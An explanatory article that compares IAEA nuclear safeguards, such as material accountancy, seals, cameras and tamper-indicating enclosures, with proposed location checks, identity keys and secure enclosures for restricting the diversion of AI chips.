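# IAEA containment and surveillance compared with hardware-enabled governance of AI chips

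## What nuclear safeguards and chip export controls each try to detect

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states keep their declared nuclear material in peaceful use. These checks, called safeguards, apply in 192 states, according to Madden (2026), an IAEA evaluator writing in *Viewpoint*. Inspectors cannot be everywhere, so they leave seals, cameras and radiation sensors in place and later use them to work out whether anyone moved or touched the material while they were away.

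AI chips now raise a similar worry. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful ones to China and some other countries, but it often cannot tell where a chip goes after the first sale. Researchers and members of Congress have therefore proposed technical checks on the chips themselves, and some of these checks closely resemble the IAEA's equipment.

Both systems try to detect diversion, which means moving nuclear material or chips from the declared user, place or purpose to a forbidden one. The IAEA has a state's own accounts of its nuclear material and can measure the material itself. But US authorities have no such complete records for chips abroad, which affects what any device on a chip could achieve.

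### Counting and measuring nuclear material

A state with a safeguards agreement reports to the IAEA what nuclear material it holds and where. Inspectors then make their own measurements and compare them with the declared figures and the plant operator's records. The IAEA handbook *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) calls this nuclear material accountancy and treats it as the basic method of verification.

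How precisely inspectors need to measure depends on how a thief or a cheating state might have taken the material. If whole fuel assemblies or drums are missing (a "gross defect"), inspectors can detect this by counting the items and taking a quick radiation reading to confirm that each one matches its label. To detect whether part of a drum's contents has been removed (a "partial defect"), they weigh the drum and measure the neutrons or gamma rays coming from it, which gives the amount of material to within a few per cent. The hardest case to detect is a "bias defect", where small amounts disappear over a long period. For this, inspectors take samples for chemical and physical analysis in a laboratory, with errors typically below 1%.

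Counting works well for solid items such as fuel rods. Plants that enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel handle it as gas, liquid or powder, and there the books never balance exactly. Accountants of nuclear material work out the following sum for each period:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The gap would be zero if measurements were perfect and nothing had been stolen. In practice, measurement errors and residues in the pipework raise or lower it, and evaluators have to judge whether it is bigger than those causes can explain. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes routine evaluations of this kind for every such plant that holds or processes more than one "significant quantity" of material.

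A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material that could be enough to make a nuclear explosive. The IAEA sets it at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Uranium-235 is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and highly enriched uranium contains at least 20% of it. In 2023 the IAEA had 235,939 significant quantities under safeguards.

A significant quantity of plutonium, 8 kg, is very little compared with the amount a large plant processes. The IAEA's *Surveying Safeguarded Material 24/7* gives the capacity of the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in Japan as 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. One per cent of that is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Random measurement errors partly cancel over many batches, but errors from an instrument that always reads slightly high or low add up. At full capacity, a constant error of 0.1% would be enough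 to hide a significant quantity each year. Better laboratories can reduce such errors only up to a point, which is one reason the IAEA also monitors how the material moves.

The IAEA also has timeliness goals, which set how soon after a diversion it should detect the loss of one significant quantity. They roughly match the time a state would need to turn the material into a weapon. The goal is one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, since a state would first have to separate them out, and one year for natural and low-enriched uranium. The agency can miss these goals. The IAEA (2026) reports that at the end of July 2025, after military attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities, it reminded Iran that the one-month goal applied and that verification of the country's highly enriched uranium was already overdue.

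### What seals and cameras add to the accounts

An inspector's measurement establishes only what was present when she made it. If she weighs a drum on Monday, she can't know from that measurement alone whether its contents have changed by Friday. Safeguards specialists use "continuity of knowledge" to mean justified confidence that what an inspector last verified has not changed since. Inspectors maintain it mainly through containment and surveillance, which means seals, enclosures and cameras.

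According to the IAEA handbook, containment and surveillance devices should give assurance that material follows its set routes, that its container remains intact, and that it passes the points where it is measured. They also save work by letting inspectors remeasure material less often, which matters because inspectors have many sites to cover. By the IAEA's count, its staff spent 14,302 days in the field on verification in 2023, when 1,367 facilities and other locations were under safeguards. That averages about ten and a half days a year for each place, although large plants take far more and minor stores far less.

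Devices can also monitor facilities that inspectors have trouble reaching. The IAEA told its member states that remote data collection, sensors and seals helped maintain continuity of knowledge at such facilities in the year to June 2025, particularly in Ukraine. It put the availability of this equipment above 99.9%, calculated as one minus the ratio of system failures to total uses. That figure measures how rarely the equipment breaks down and does not show how often it would catch a skilled cheat.

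Seals and cameras cannot replace the material accounts. An intact seal on a drum is evidence that the contents have not changed since the drum was sealed, but it does not show what they are. If a state declared a drum of sand as uranium oxide and an inspector sealed it by mistake, the intact seal would not reveal the error. Cameras show movement but, as the IAEA points out, cannot detect radiation levels. When a seal breaks or a camera fails, inspectors usually measure the material again, which helps only if they have an earlier measurement to compare it with.

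Another gap is that containment and surveillance cover only declared material, since inspectors cannot seal a container they don't know about. For undeclared material, the IAEA relies on other tools, such as environmental samples, satellite images and the wider access that some states grant under an additional protocol. In 2024, 137 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful activities in 75 of them. For another 61, it could conclude this only for declared material, because it was still evaluating whether there was any undeclared material.

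The IAEA verified more than 24,000 seals in 2025 and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The latest count of remotely monitored sites is from the end of 2024, when the IAEA was receiving data remotely from 167 facilities. At that time it had 1,359 cameras of its own in use or ready for use at 231 facilities, and it shared another 411 that belonged to state or regional authorities. It also had 180 unattended monitoring systems, which are sensors that record for long periods with no inspector present. The IAEA handbook's figures for 2009 were 1,133 cameras and about 28,000 seals verified. The camera network has grown since then, while the number of seals verified in a year has, if anything, fallen, though the two counts may not cover exactly the same devices.

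### Why the United States restricts AI chips

An AI chip is a processor that performs a very large number of simple calculations at once, which is most of what training and running an AI model involves. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, and the best-known designer is the American company Nvidia. Manufacturers build the chips into servers, and operators link thousands of servers in a data centre. A single chip has little strategic value, but tens of thousands working together can train an advanced model.

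*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the research group C4ADS, explains that states want to keep a lead in AI chips for geopolitical and technological advantage. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, enforces the American restrictions. Its rules extend to chips that other countries manufacture with American inputs and technology.

The controls have changed several times. Early measures dealt with chipmaking equipment or with particular companies, such as Huawei in 2019. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report from a research institute that tracks computing power, dates the general controls on advanced chips to October 2022. The Commerce Department tightened them a year later. In April 2025 it added a licence requirement for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. It lifted that restriction in July, and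 China then restricted H20 imports. By April 2026 the written rules had loosened again. Someone checking for chip diversion therefore has to account for the date of a shipment, because the same chip can be legal to ship in one month and illegal in another, whereas the significant quantity for plutonium is fixed at 8 kg.

### How chips leave the legal trade

In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology describes two features of the chip trade that help smugglers. American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but the chips are made outside the United States, where American police and customs officers can't easily intercept them. Designers also tend not to sell directly to the final user. A chip may go from the designer to a server manufacturer, then to a distributor, then to a reseller,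 and somebody could divert it at each sale.

Kondi found traces of this in public records. Between July 2025 and January 2026, Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, which sellers had bundled into much larger contracts. Kondi also found 50 shipments of restricted chips in trade data for 2023 to 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million and went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. These numbers are much smaller than the totals other researchers estimate, and Kondi expects them to understate the trade because they include only chips named in documents.

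BIS looks for such cases using trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and visits to customers overseas. None of these sources is a measured inventory, and BIS has no equivalent of the IAEA's significant quantity or one-month goal. Feldgoise tells Tavenner that stopping all smuggling would be impossible, and that the broad aim is to detect and disrupt large smuggling rings to reduce diversion. That seems a sensible aim for a police operation, but it sets no amount or deadline against which to test a new device.

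### How many chips smugglers have moved

Since there is no inventory to check, researchers have to estimate losses from the cases that come to light. The most detailed estimate, from Epoch AI, has a median of 466,000 AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, with a 90% interval from 211,000 to about 1.1 million. Because chips differ in power, Epoch AI also converts these figures into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, which gives a median of 660,000 and an interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China, and the top of the range would be more than half.

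Epoch AI estimated these figures in two ways. On the export side, it added up the allegations in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total to account for claims that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, then scaled it up to account for undiscovered smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. The scaling is the weak point because it assumes that roughly a quarter of diversion is discovered, a guess based partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch AI allows for a range of 10% to 80%, and the same known cases imply a total eight times larger at 10% than at 80%.

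The other estimate starts from the sellers inside China. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed there were between 38 and 150 of them, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It multiplied the number of sellers by the chips each handled, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This method gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents for the two years, with an even wider interval. The combined figure gives more weight to the export-side estimate, for which indictments supply some firm quantities.

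Other published estimates are of a similar size. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated about 140,000 chips for 2024, compared with Epoch AI's 169,000, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 378,000 for both years together. Their agreement is only limited support for the figures, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI took its assumptions about Chinese sellers largely from CNAS. Some of the underlying evidence is also thin. The CNAS working paper (2025) counted 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces, implying a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but described these data as patchy and probably unreliable.

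Customs records provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Such a gap can have innocent causes, but its size is consistent with large-scale smuggling through at least one country. Overall, the evidence supports an estimate of "hundreds of thousands of chips" fairly well but provides little support for a more exact figure.

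All these estimates count only chips physically taken into China, so they exclude computing power that Chinese companies rent from data centres elsewhere. Epoch AI notes that American rules generally permit such rentals, subject to limits on the customer and the purpose of the work. Even a perfect record of chip locations would not show who is using the chips remotely.

### The proposed checks on chips

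A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature that helps verify or enforce a rule about a chip. It can be part of the chip itself, its firmware (the built-in software that starts and controls the chip) or its enclosure. The proposals closest to the IAEA's methods have three functions.

Location verification is any method of checking that a chip is where its owner or exporter claims it is. It is the function that US legislators have taken up in the proposed Chip Security Act. Some methods require no changes to the chip. For example, an inspector can visit a data centre and read serial numbers. The method that has attracted the most interest measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted computer.

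An attestation is a message about a device's identity or software, signed with a secret key held inside the device. Usage attestation would extend this to what a chip has computed, or how much, so it could help detect the remote rental that location checks miss.

A secure enclosure is a casing around the chip that would detect tampering, resist it, or respond to it, for instance by erasing the secret keys. The other two functions depend on this kind of protection, because an owner who could open the device and copy the key could forge signed messages.

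The table pairs these proposals with nuclear techniques. The match is closest for enclosures and loosest for location, because the IAEA establishes where an item is mainly by sending an inspector to look.

| Nuclear technique | What it helps to establish | Chip counterpart | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting items at a declared facility | The declared items are present | Location verification | The chip is where its owner or exporter claims |
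| Seal with unique markings | This is the same container, and nobody has opened it | Secret identity key inside the chip | This is the same chip that the exporter sold |
| Tamper-indicating enclosure around equipment | Nobody has interfered with the camera or sensor | Secure enclosure | Nobody has opened or altered the chip |
| Cameras and unattended sensors | Activity at the plant matches the declaration | Usage attestation | The chip's computing matches what its user declared |

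## Seals on nuclear containers and identity keys inside chips

IAEA seals are meant only to leave evidence of tampering. They give no physical protection, and anyone with wire cutters can get past the most common type. The closest counterpart on an AI chip is a secret key inside the chip, which lets it identify itself over a network. Seals and keys both rely on a feature that a cheat would find very hard to copy, but a key isn't tied to the chip's surroundings the way a seal is tied to one closed container.

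### The container, the wire and the seal

The IAEA handbook divides a sealing system into the containment around the material (such as a drum or cask), the means of applying the seal (often a metal wire) and the seal itself. Inspectors must examine all three, because a thief needs to defeat only one. He could cut a hole in the back of the drum and weld it shut, cut the wire and splice it, or swap the seal for a convincing copy.

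The container can be the hardest part to check. *Containment and Surveillance* (2013), a set of training slides from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory that designs seals, describes this as a complex issue that had not yet received enough attention. Plants choose their own storage containers, so the IAEA has to check many types that it doesn't own. One method is to scan part of the surface with a laser and map its cracks, pits, corrosion and dents. If somebody has cut and re-welded the metal, a new map will differ from the old one. According to the IAEA, inspectors used this method on casks of spent fuel in Canada in 2024.

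Engineers have worked on a probe that induces small electric currents in the seal's wire to detect whether it has been cut and spliced. In its handbook, the IAEA expected inspectors to have the probe in 2012, but Sandia still listed it as under investigation in slides a year later.

### The metal cap seal

The IAEA has used its metal cap seal since 1966, when it adapted a design from the US tax service. The seal is the size of a coin, is made of copper and brass, and has two halves, a base and a cap.

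Before a seal goes into the field, staff scratch the inside and smear it with solder to leave random marks, then photograph them. At the plant, an inspector passes a wire around whatever she wants to keep shut, threads the ends into the seal and snaps the cap onto the base. When she returns, which may be several years later, she first checks the wire and the container for damage. According to Wagman's *Small device, big effect*, she then cuts the wire and takes it with the seal to headquarters in Vienna, where staff open the seal and compare the marks inside with the original photograph.

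The metal in each seal costs perhaps a dollar, but checking the seals is expensive. Heidi Smartt, who develops seals at Sandia, told the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International that the checks occupy about two IAEA staff. They handle and study each returned seal for signs of tampering, which she called relatively subjective. The inspector leaves the plant without knowing the result, so if the seal is a fake, the thief gains the time it takes to get the seal to Vienna and examine it.

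More than 17,000 of the 27,900 seals that the IAEA verified in 2021 were passive seals, which need no power while in place. The agency uses them on containers, hatches and valves, and on its own cameras and sensors.

### Seals that inspectors can check on site

The COBRA seal replaces the wire with a loop of multi-strand plastic optical fibre. When the inspector closes the seal, a blade cuts into the bundle and blocks some of the strands at random. If she shines a light into the ends of the loop, the blocked strands stay dark and the others light up. She photographs this pattern straight away and compares it with a new photograph on each later visit. Someone who cut and replaced the loop would have to block the same strands to reproduce the pattern. A later version, COBRA V, also has reflective particles scattered through the plastic body, which show up in the same photograph.

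COBRA seals cost about a hundred dollars each and take longer to fit than metal ones, which may explain why the IAEA has used far fewer of them. The IAEA's *Equipment Used in Safeguards*, a photo essay from 2014, reports about 1,000 COBRA seals in the field, compared with about 20,000 metal seals used every year.

The agency wanted a cheap, simple seal that inspectors could also check on site. It published about 40 requirements in 2020 and presented its own design, the field-verifiable passive seal, in 2022. The new seal is made of aluminium and polycarbonate, has unique patterns etched into its surfaces, and needs no tools, batteries or maintenance. The inspector attaches it, takes three reference photographs with a reader that has its own lens and light, and enters the seal's location. The reader sends the details and photographs to headquarters. On a later visit, an inspector takes new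 photographs and compares them with the first set. Inspectors used to write down who attached and checked each seal, and when, but the reader now records this automatically.

Wider use was due to begin in 2023. In August 2025 the IAEA still described the change from the metal cap as gradual, so inspectors currently work with both types.

### Identity and integrity

An inspector checks any of these seals for identity (whether it is the one she left there) and integrity (whether anybody has opened it). *Puck Passive Loop Seal* (White, Parada and colleagues, 2024) lists these among the IAEA's separate requirements. A seal must have a feature that inspectors can measure but nobody can reproduce, and it must be impossible to take the wire out and put it back without detection.

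Inspectors need to check both the wire and the marks on the seal body. If a thief splices the wire, the marks will still match their photograph, and if he replaces the whole seal, the wire will be intact but the marks won't match.

The IAEA's underwater sealing bolts have separate parts for identification and for detecting removal. Each bolt replaces an ordinary one in the lid of a container, and it holds a random arrangement of metal discs and a fragile part that breaks when anyone removes the bolt. An inspector sends ultrasonic pulses through the bolt and compares the reflections with an earlier reading. The discs are still recognisable if the fragile part has broken, so the inspector can tell that this is the right bolt and that somebody has removed it.

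It can be difficult to make a seal that reveals tampering without causing false alarms. White and colleagues built a prototype seal called the Puck, filled with coloured beads whose arrangement identifies it. The beads turn black if air gets in, so damage should be obvious at a glance. Of 83 Pucks assembled for testing, one changed colour without tampering and another four did so when the researchers inserted the wires. More seriously, Pucks with openings for a wire darkened with age. After three or four months, some were dark enough for an inspector to suspect a break-in, a major drawback in a device that may have to stay in place for years.

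Inspectors can also check some seals from a distance. Smartt's *Puck and Puck/SAW Loop Seals (Final Report)* describes a version of the Puck with a small acoustic chip that monitors the seal's wire and returns an identifier when a reader sends it a signal. It is intended for dry stores of spent fuel, where inspectors have many containers to check and receive a dose of radiation while checking them. An AI chip with an identity key can do something fairly similar, but it has no wire to monitor.

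### How a chip identifies itself

An identity key is a pair of linked numbers, a private key and a public key. The private key stays inside the chip, which uses it to sign messages. Other people can have the public key, which lets them check a signature but not produce one.

The manufacturer can fix the private key in the hardware. Nvidia does something like this in its data-centre GPUs, which have what *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) calls a hardware-fused device identity. Alternatively, the device can derive its key from tiny accidental differences in manufacture. Engineers call a measurement of these differences a physical unclonable function, or PUF. Sandia National Laboratories compares it to a fingerprint, because nobody designs or controls the differences and each device has its own. The scratches inside a metal cap work in much the same way.

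A public key alone does not show who made the chip, so the manufacturer issues a certificate, a signed statement that the key belongs to a genuine device. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes a network card whose certificate the company installs during manufacture and stores in memory that later users can't overwrite. For a network switch, NVIDIA describes a chain of certificates in which the company's root authority certifies an intermediate authority, which certifies one at each factory, which certifies the individual device. Someone checking a device can follow the chain up to the root, the only authority they need to trust in advance. However, a thief who stole a factory's signing key could certify fake devices.

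To check a chip, the verifier sends it a random number. The chip adds this number to a report on its firmware and settings, signs the result with a key authenticated by its certificates, and sends it back. The verifier then confirms that the certificates trace back to the manufacturer, that the signature is valid and that the random number is the one she sent. In Nvidia's format the number is 32 bytes long, so there are 2²⁵⁶ possible values, and it is practically impossible for a cheat to have recorded a suitable reply in advance.

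Intel already runs a service that checks Nvidia's commercial H100 and B200 chips, up to eight at a time (Intel, 2026). For each chip, the sample result in its documentation gives the model, an identifying number, the random number, and the driver and firmware versions. It also shows whether the signature was valid and whether the manufacturer has revoked any of the certificates.

### What the key cannot show

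The chip entries in Intel's sample do not list a server, building or country. The service can also check the server's main processor, but it collects that evidence separately, and valid results for both do not show that the chip and processor have been together since sale. A chip moved to another suitable server could still pass the same test.

Intel and Nvidia designed these checks for customers who rent chips in someone else's data centre and want to know that the chips are genuine and running approved software. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that the GPU's protected mode has to work with a protected mode on the main processor, which keeps a customer's data secret from the people who run the machine. These customers have little reason to care whether a chip was moved within the data centre last week, but an export control officer would care if it had been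 in another country.

IAEA seals and chip identity keys establish identity in the same way, but the chip has nothing that corresponds to the seal's wire or the container.

| Nuclear sealing system | Chip with an identity key |
|---|---|
| Random marks on or inside the seal | Private key inside the chip |
| Reference photograph | Public key in the maker's certificate |
| Inspector compares new and old photographs | Verifier checks the signature on a new random number |
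| Wire or fibre loop | No counterpart |
| Closed container | No counterpart |

The proposed casings around chips, discussed in the next section, would fill part of this gap. They would show whether somebody had opened them, but a casing can move with the chip, just as the key does.

Sandia's SecuritySeal connects a key to a container with a film that sticks across the opening of a box or the door of a truck. The prototype is a little bigger than a credit card. The film contains a network of electrical resistances, and the device derives its private key from their exact values. If anyone lifts or slides the film, the resistances and the key change, and the seal can no longer reply correctly to a challenge. One signed reply therefore gives evidence of both identity and integrity. A PUF inside an AI chip would not show whether the chip had been moved, because the differences it measures are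 all within the chip and stay the same when the chip moves. To show that a chip had stayed in its server, the measured material would have to extend across the join between them, and even that would not detect someone moving the whole server.

Keys have an advantage over seals once something has gone missing. If a thief cuts the wire on a drum and takes the plutonium powder, the seal can't help anyone recognise the powder later. A stolen chip still has its key. If it replies to a challenge from somewhere unexpected, the verifier can identify it and, if sales records exist, trace its first buyer. This works only if the chip replies and its key is still secret. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, regard protecting the private key as the main security problem for remote location checks, because anyone who extracted it could make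 the chip appear to be somewhere else.

Keys also stay in use much longer than seals. White and colleagues recommend replacing seals periodically, since a seal that stays in place for years gives an adversary more time to plan an attack. Old designs need replacing too, in case someone has found a weakness in them. In Intel's sample, the certificates for the chip's identity expire on 31 December 9999. The manufacturer can revoke a certificate if it learns of a problem, but it can't send someone to install a new key as an inspector would fit a new seal.

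Seals and chip keys also differ in who holds the reference they are checked against. The IAEA photographs its own seals and keeps the pictures. For a chip, the manufacturer creates and certifies the identity, and Intel's service relies on Nvidia for certificate checks even when it examines the rest of the evidence itself. The US government may accept this when the manufacturer is American, but China would have more reason to object if the two countries ever used such keys to check on each other.

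*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* describes a way to identify a GPU without the manufacturer's keys, using small differences in the timing of its memory. The verifier could also add its own certificate. Nvidia's network card has spare slots for customers' certificates, but a certificate installed there identifies the card, not the GPUs beside it.

### Putting seals on servers and racks

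The most direct way to copy the IAEA's approach would be to put tamper-indicating seals on servers or the racks that hold them. An intact seal would be evidence that the chips inside had stayed there, which an identity key can't provide.

The idea comes mainly from research on verifying a future AI treaty, where the closest proposals concern inspections and monitoring equipment. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) calls the IAEA's seals the most significant precedent for inspecting hardware in detail. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests putting the devices that would monitor a data centre in tamper-evident enclosures, with inspectors routinely checking a random sample. The IAEA similarly seals its own cameras. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors count the chips and install security cameras, mainly to ensure that declared chips do not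 leave.

Servers are hard to seal because technicians have to open them to replace failed chips, memory and power supplies, whereas a drum of plutonium in storage can stay shut for years. Each repair would break a seal, and someone would then have to check whether it was a repair or a theft.

A hypothetical data centre with 100,000 chips, eight to a server, would need 12,500 seals, one for each server. That is a little under half the 27,900 seals that the IAEA verified worldwide in 2021. If technicians opened one server in twenty for repairs each year, they would break 625 seals, or about twelve a week. Sealing racks of eight servers instead would cut the number of seals to about 1,560, but technicians would still have to break a seal for each of the 625 repairs, and each time they would expose 64 chips instead of eight.

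Electronic seals like the IAEA's could reduce this burden. They send light through a fibre loop and record when each opening happens and how long it lasts, so a plant can open and close one repeatedly without destroying it. The agency lets the operator's staff attach these seals, as long as an inspector verifies them before anyone removes them. A data centre could follow a similar procedure, and an inspector could later compare the recorded openings with the repair log. However, electronic seals can cost a few thousand dollars each. At an assumed $2,000 per seal, sealing 12,500 servers would cost $25 million, which is small compared with the price of 100,000 advanced chips but large for a government inspectorate.

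A record of openings also does not show what the technician did. Identity keys would help, because after each repair the inspector could challenge every chip in the server and compare the identities with the previous list. She would need a direct connection to the server, since a reply over the network might come from a chip elsewhere, and timing the reply gives only a rough limit on the chip's distance. The operator would also have to keep the failed chips for her to count, or someone could report a working chip as broken and sell it.

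Inspectors may be able to check a sample of servers instead of every one. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes that they choose chips at random by their unique identifiers, ask the operator for access and look for tampering. They could check seals the same way. If somebody had stolen the chips from 100 of the 12,500 servers, inspectors who checked 300 servers at random would have about a 91% chance of picking at least one of the emptied ones. If the thief had emptied only one server, the chance would be 2.4%. Sampling is therefore suited to detecting large-scale diversion, which is also the broad aim of American enforcement, but it would miss most small thefts.

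Ordinary seals would be easier to use before the chips reach a data centre. Avellar (2026) notes in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that timed replies reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. A chip in a crate has no power and can't sign anything, but it also needs no repairs, so nobody has a good reason to open the crate. An exporter could seal it at the factory and send the reference photographs ahead. Someone independent of the buyer would still have to check the seal in person when the crate arrived, and the seal would no longer protect the chips once they were taken out and installed in servers.

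## Tamper-indicating enclosures and proposed secure enclosures for AI chips

A thief can cut through the side of a container and repair the hole without breaking the seal, so inspectors also need a way to check the walls. The IAEA has several, and researchers have proposed enclosures for AI chips that would detect a breach and disable the chip. The chip enclosures are harder to build because AI chips give off a lot of heat, exchange huge amounts of data with other chips and sometimes break down.

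### Evidence, resistance and response

Tamper evidence is a lasting sign, such as a broken seal, that somebody has interfered with an object. Tamper resistance makes interference slow or difficult. Tamper response is an automatic reaction to interference, such as erasing secret keys, which requires sensors that detect the attack while it is happening.

A material that resists tampering can also provide evidence of it, but only if damage to the material is visible. Entrust's *Physical Security* describes a device for storing cryptographic keys whose electronics are coated in epoxy. The epoxy resists attack, but it is inside the case, where users can't see damage to it, so they have to rely on a seal on the outside for evidence of tampering.

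Evidence of tampering is useful only if someone inspects it, and by then a thief may have had months to use what he took. An enclosure that responds to tampering works without an inspector, but it can also trigger by mistake.

### How the IAEA checks the walls

A tamper-indicating enclosure is one whose walls show signs of an attack. *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures, a Current Survey* (Smartt and Gastelum, 2015) describes several types. Some IAEA cameras have cases of anodised aluminium, which has an oxide surface, so a cut exposes the different-looking metal underneath. The IAEA also powder-coats its equipment cabinets, which makes repairs easier to see. Other enclosures have optical fibres in their walls, and a hole interrupts the light passing through the fibres. A whole room can serve as an enclosure if inspectors put a tamper-indicating coating on its walls, floor and ceiling.

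Inspectors can choose what a container is made of only when they own it. The plant owns most containers of nuclear material and may not allow anyone to coat or alter them. Inspectors can instead measure the container as it is and compare the result with a later measurement. One technique induces small electric currents in the metal, which responds differently after it has been drilled, plugged or re-welded.

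The laser mapping described in the previous section works on the same principle. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre developed the system, which uses interference between light waves to produce a three-dimensional image of the surface. The centre also developed a laser system that identifies individual cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that enrichment plants process, by irregularities in their surfaces. A portable unit records the cylinders that a plant's operator expects to use over the coming months, and a fixed unit identifies them as they move between process areas.

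According to the IAEA handbook, a comprehensive check must cover a container's entire surface, including its welds. The laser mapping system scans only part of the surface, so a match on the lid would not reveal a hole in the base. Smartt and Gastelum note that inspectors may not be able to reach the back or underside of a large container. Sensors inside the walls avoid this problem, but they need power and a record that a thief can't reset. Coatings and special metals need no power, but ordinary work in a nuclear plant can scratch them and make an honest operator look suspicious.

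### The electronic optical sealing system

The IAEA's electronic optical sealing system (EOSS), described earlier, combines a seal that records each opening of a fibre loop with an enclosure that responds to tampering. According to the IAEA's 2011 handbook, the seal sends a pulse of light around the loop about every 125 milliseconds to confirm that the loop is closed. The fibre is 9 micrometres across, about a tenth of the width of a human hair, and in 2011 the IAEA knew of no way to cut and splice it between two pulses.

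A thief might do better to attack the electronics and make the seal report that the loop had stayed closed. Small switches in the seal detect anyone opening the housing, and a foil containing very fine wires lines the whole inside, so a drill would break a wire. In either case the seal deletes the keys it uses to authenticate and encrypt its data, so the thief can't sign a false record even if he gets the circuit board.

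Cutting the power doesn't help an attacker either, because an emergency battery inside the protected part always keeps enough power in reserve to erase the keys. That battery lasts about ten years. The main batteries, two lithium AA cells, last two years and sit in an outer housing, where IAEA staff can replace them without entering the protected part.

When attacked, the EOSS destroys what it needs to authenticate itself. This leaves evidence of the attack but does not harm the nuclear material. An inspector who finds that the seal can't authenticate itself fits a new one and usually has to measure the material again.

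### The flexHEG proposal

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposed a much more ambitious enclosure. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would put an AI chip, its memory and a second processor inside one secure enclosure. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the work.

The second processor, called the guarantee processor, would sit between the AI chip and everything outside. It could examine the data and instructions going in and out, check them against a set of rules, and sign a statement of the result without disclosing the user's code or data. It could also disable the chip if, for example, the owner had not installed a firmware update for three months. The proposal is mainly for agreements between states that do not trust each other, so it calls for a design that anyone can inspect.

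If someone breached the enclosure, a tamper-detection circuit would erase the secrets on both processors, including the private key for signing statements. The circuit could also be designed to disable the AI chip permanently by blowing many microscopic fuses. It would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. Otherwise, a hacker who found a flaw in the guarantee processor might be able to destroy thousands of chips.

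*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers when an enclosure must disable a chip in response to tampering and when evidence of tampering is enough. Evidence is enough for verifying what chips have already done, provided that inspectors would discover tampering with a large number of them. It is not enough for enforcing a promise about future use, because the owner could openly break the enclosures and then use the chips without restriction. In that case, the enclosure has to disable the chip before the owner can get around the rules.

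### Detecting a breach and disabling the chip

An enclosure can detect a hole much as the EOSS does, with a mesh of conductors in its walls. Petrie and Aarne suggest measuring the mesh's resistance or capacitance (its ability to store charge), since damage changes both. Extra sensors could detect attacks that use lasers, radiation, abnormal voltage or sudden temperature changes.

*Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) describes another method, in which a transmitter and receiver record how radio waves travel around the inside of a computer and raise an alarm if the pattern changes a lot. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) points out that a determined attacker could build a copy of the enclosure and use it to work out how the sensor would react. The waves also have to reach most of the interior, or a tool could enter through a part they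 miss.

The mesh could also serve as a physical unclonable function. The device would derive its key from the mesh's exact electrical properties, as Sandia's SecuritySeal does with its film. A hole would then destroy the key even if the device had no battery. However, deriving the key might take seconds, whereas active sensors can respond in milliseconds. Losing the key would disable the chip only if the chip needed something the key unlocked, such as its firmware. An attacker who obtained one unencrypted copy of that firmware, perhaps from an employee of the manufacturer, might be able to run all of their own chips with it.

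For a permanent shutdown, Petrie and Aarne describe three options:

- Capacitors could charge up during normal use and then send a damaging voltage through the chip. Engineers could add these to existing designs.
- Antifuses are tiny connections that start open and close for good under a high voltage. A manufacturer could spread thousands or millions of them through a chip that works only when they are in the right pattern, but this has to be part of the chip's design from the start.
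- Nanothermite, a material that burns very hot, could destroy parts of the chip's surface. This is the most experimental option.

### Heat and data

Two lithium AA cells hold at most about 17 watt-hours, so an EOSS that runs on them for two years uses no more than about a milliwatt on average. Nvidia's B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, around a million times as much, and all of it has to leave the enclosure.

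The enclosure's wall could go between the chip and its cooler, but would then have to be very thin and conduct heat extremely well. If the wall surrounded both, the coolant would need a way through. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest vents filled with metallised foam, which would let air through but leave no straight path for a tool. A radio sensor could check that the shape of the foam had not changed. For liquid cooling, the pipes could pass through a similar barrier, or liquid could circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall.

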